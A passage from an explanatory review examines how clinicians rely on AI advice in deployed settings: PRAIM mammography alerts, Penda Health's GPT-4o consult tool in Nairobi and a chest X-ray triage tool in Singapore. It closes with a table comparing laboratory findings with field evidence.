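Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. If later screening found cancer in 100 of those women, the radiologists would have accepted 204 of 304 correct alerts (a RAIR of 67 per cent) and rejected 1,056 of 1,929 wrong ones (an RSR of 55 per cent). If it found cancer in 400, the RAIR would be only 34 per cent. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, which could provide a rare estimate of both measures from real practice.

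The "normal" tags also allow a rough check on whether radiologists rely too much on the AI when it flags nothing. Radiologists referred 5.2 per cent of tagged examinations for discussion in the AI group and 5.1 per cent in the other group, so the tags did not obviously make them complacent. They found fewer cancers among tagged examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000, compared with 2.3). That could mean they missed some, but the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the gap could reflect chance or differences between the groups. Some radiologists in the group without AI had also seen the tags in their worklist before switching software.

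Even with a perfect correction for self-selection, the study would not isolate the effect of a single AI model. Every radiologist in the AI group had received training, and the company updated its AI models three times during the study. The sorted worklist and the timing of the alerts may have mattered as much as the model's accuracy. More detection also doesn't necessarily save lives. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

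### Primary care in Nairobi

At Penda Health, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. The AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a language model, during the visit. The tool then shows green if the model finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can then continue without changing anything.

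In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians graded the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

In the main part of the study, the AI group made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits, a worthwhile improvement that still left many errors.

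The tool had much less effect in its first month. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though clinicians in only one group could see the alerts. Without the group whose alerts were hidden, Penda might have credited the tool with every visit that ended without an unresolved red alert.

Penda's managers thought the alerts were generally good, so they tried to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Managers also told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other group.

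Korom and colleagues attribute much of the later benefit to this campaign. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month and 13 per cent afterwards. But Penda had also made the tool faster, improved its prompts and given clinicians a month to get used to it. The two estimates are imprecise enough to overlap, and the reduction in test-ordering errors was slightly smaller in the later period. The study randomised access to the tool but not the coaching, so it can't separate the campaign's effect from the effects of these other changes. Penda could have done so by coaching only half of the clinicians who had the tool.

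The campaign also encouraged agreement with the alerts, which isn't the same as appropriate reliance. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Rightly ignoring such an alert would have worsened that clinician's ranking. The alerts were informative but not always right. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended with an unresolved red treatment alert, compared with 34 per cent of those that ended with a green one.

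Other features of the study make its results harder to interpret. The graders saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. Two physicians grading the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Visits also took longer with AI, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and the extra time might have helped even without the software. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

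Clinicians may fail to act on an alert because they didn't see it, not because they distrust the tool. During the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The investigators couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the display was unreliable at the time. A log of only alerts and actions wouldn't have shown whether the clinician had ignored the alerts or never seen them.

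Patients did not clearly benefit. Among those who answered a follow-up call about a week after their visit, 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether patients go elsewhere for care is no better a measure of benefit. They did so less often when the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicine, presumably because they had received the medicine they wanted.

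A second, smaller trial followed from April to July 2025, with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. One clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The tool prompted this examination but did not make the diagnosis, so a measure of whether Njeri accepted its diagnosis would have missed its contribution.

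The trial mainly tested whether AI support reduced treatment failures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. WEMU reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the fall in the odds of failure after adjustment, and the results were compatible with anything from a 45 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with AI (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654).

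Treatment rarely fails in primary care, and one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Random assignment removed the self-selection that affected PRAIM, but the two groups worked in the same clinics, so they weren't entirely separate. In the earlier study, one clinician noticed that colleagues without AI were also writing better notes.

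### Chest X-rays in Singapore

Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, looked at a tool that sorts X-rays at a public clinic in Singapore. If the AI labelled an X-ray normal, the doctor could act on that result at once, and a radiologist reported on the X-ray by the next day. X-rays labelled abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. Doctors could override the AI's decision in either case.

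The researchers interviewed 20 doctors who had used the tool. Many liked being able to send patients home sooner after a "normal" result. They were more hesitant about "abnormal" results and often waited for the radiologist, because they thought the tool raised too many false alarms.

The published figures give their view some support. In an earlier test, 77 per cent of the X-rays the tool flagged were abnormal. Its sensitivity (93 per cent) and specificity (72 per cent) imply that about half of all the X-rays in that test were abnormal. If only a fifth had been, the tool would have flagged 41 per cent of the X-rays, and fewer than half of those flags would have been right. At the clinic it flagged 70 per cent of 587 X-rays, so either an unusually large share of these patients had abnormal X-rays or the tool raised more false alarms than in the test.

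Doctors who were confident at reading X-rays found the tool more useful because they were willing to act before the radiologist's report. Less confident doctors tended to wait for the report. If the interviews reflect what the doctors did, those with the most to gain from a second opinion used the tool least. Novices in the experiments followed AI more readily, which seems to contradict this finding, but they didn't have the option of waiting for a radiologist.

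Doctors were also more comfortable with the tool because radiologists stayed involved. Several said this protected both the patient and themselves, and one said it would be unfair to leave all the responsibility with the family doctor. Support from the clinic's leadership and good reports from colleagues helped too. These accounts are consistent with the ethnographies of accountability discussed earlier, and they suggest that doctors were relying on the radiologists, leadership and colleagues around the software as well as on the software itself.

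The study can't show how much each part mattered. The researchers recorded no decisions or patient outcomes, and everyone used the tool in the same workflow. Some doctors thought radiologists' reports were arriving faster, but the researchers didn't measure this. They interviewed only people who had used the tool at least once, so they excluded anyone who had refused to try it. A physician conducted the interviews at the doctors' own workplace, and one of the researchers had overseen the tool's introduction, so some doctors may have softened their criticism.

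### What only a laboratory can test

Laboratory experiments are still useful alongside these deployments, because researchers cannot ethically give clinicians deliberately wrong advice about real patients, and waiting for natural mistakes can take a very long time. Across all of PRAIM, the radiologists found 45 cancers that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one for every 10,000 women. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, each radiologist received 12 wrong suggestions in 50 cases.

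Experiments also have a reliable correct answer for each case, while in a clinic the answer may take years to emerge or never become clear. Experiments can change one thing at a time, as Bruun and colleagues did when they varied the stated source of the advice. Penda changed the tool's speed, the coaching and the social pressure within a few weeks. That was probably a sensible way to improve care, but not to find out which change worked.

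Some features are safe to test on real patients. A hospital could show confidence scores with a random half of its alerts, or ask a random half of its clinicians to record their own view before seeing the tool's advice. Researchers still need the laboratory to test deliberate errors in that advice, and to check that a new display is not obviously harmful before anyone uses it with patients.

### Which findings have field support

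| Laboratory finding | Evidence from working clinics | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians usually decide better with AI than without it | More cancers found in PRAIM; fewer errors in the notes at Penda | Clear evidence of better patient outcomes from these tools |
| Clinicians reject much correct advice | Red alerts at Penda had almost no effect at first | The outcome of each rejected alert |
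| Wrong advice misleads clinicians, including experts | Radiologists in PRAIM accepted 873 alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis | How often wrong advice harmed a patient after later checks |
| Experience partly protects against wrong advice | None in these studies | Responses to right and wrong advice, by experience |
| Explanations can persuade without informing | Doctors in Singapore found heat maps confusing when they highlighted several areas | A comparison of the same tool with and without explanations |
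| Recording a first judgement limits over-reliance | PRAIM's safety net worked this way for everyone | A comparison group that saw the alert from the start |
| The advice's source and institutional backing affect reliance | Doctors in Singapore said that their institution's support mattered; unresolved alerts fell at Penda during the campaign | A trial that varies only the endorsement or the coaching |

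The first row has the strongest support, because Penda assigned its tool at random and PRAIM, though not randomised, was very large. The second row is also fairly convincing. At first, Penda's clinicians behaved almost as if they couldn't see the alerts, although slow responses and an unreliable display partly explain this.

There is less evidence about wrong advice than the number of experiments might suggest. The 873 alerts in PRAIM led to discussions and sometimes recalls, which can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests, but they are not comparable to 873 wrong diagnoses. False reassurance is more dangerous, and it is the hardest mistake to detect in deployments because a missed cancer may not appear until years later. For now, the best evidence that clinicians accept false reassurance comes from experiments, and how often they do so in practice is unknown.
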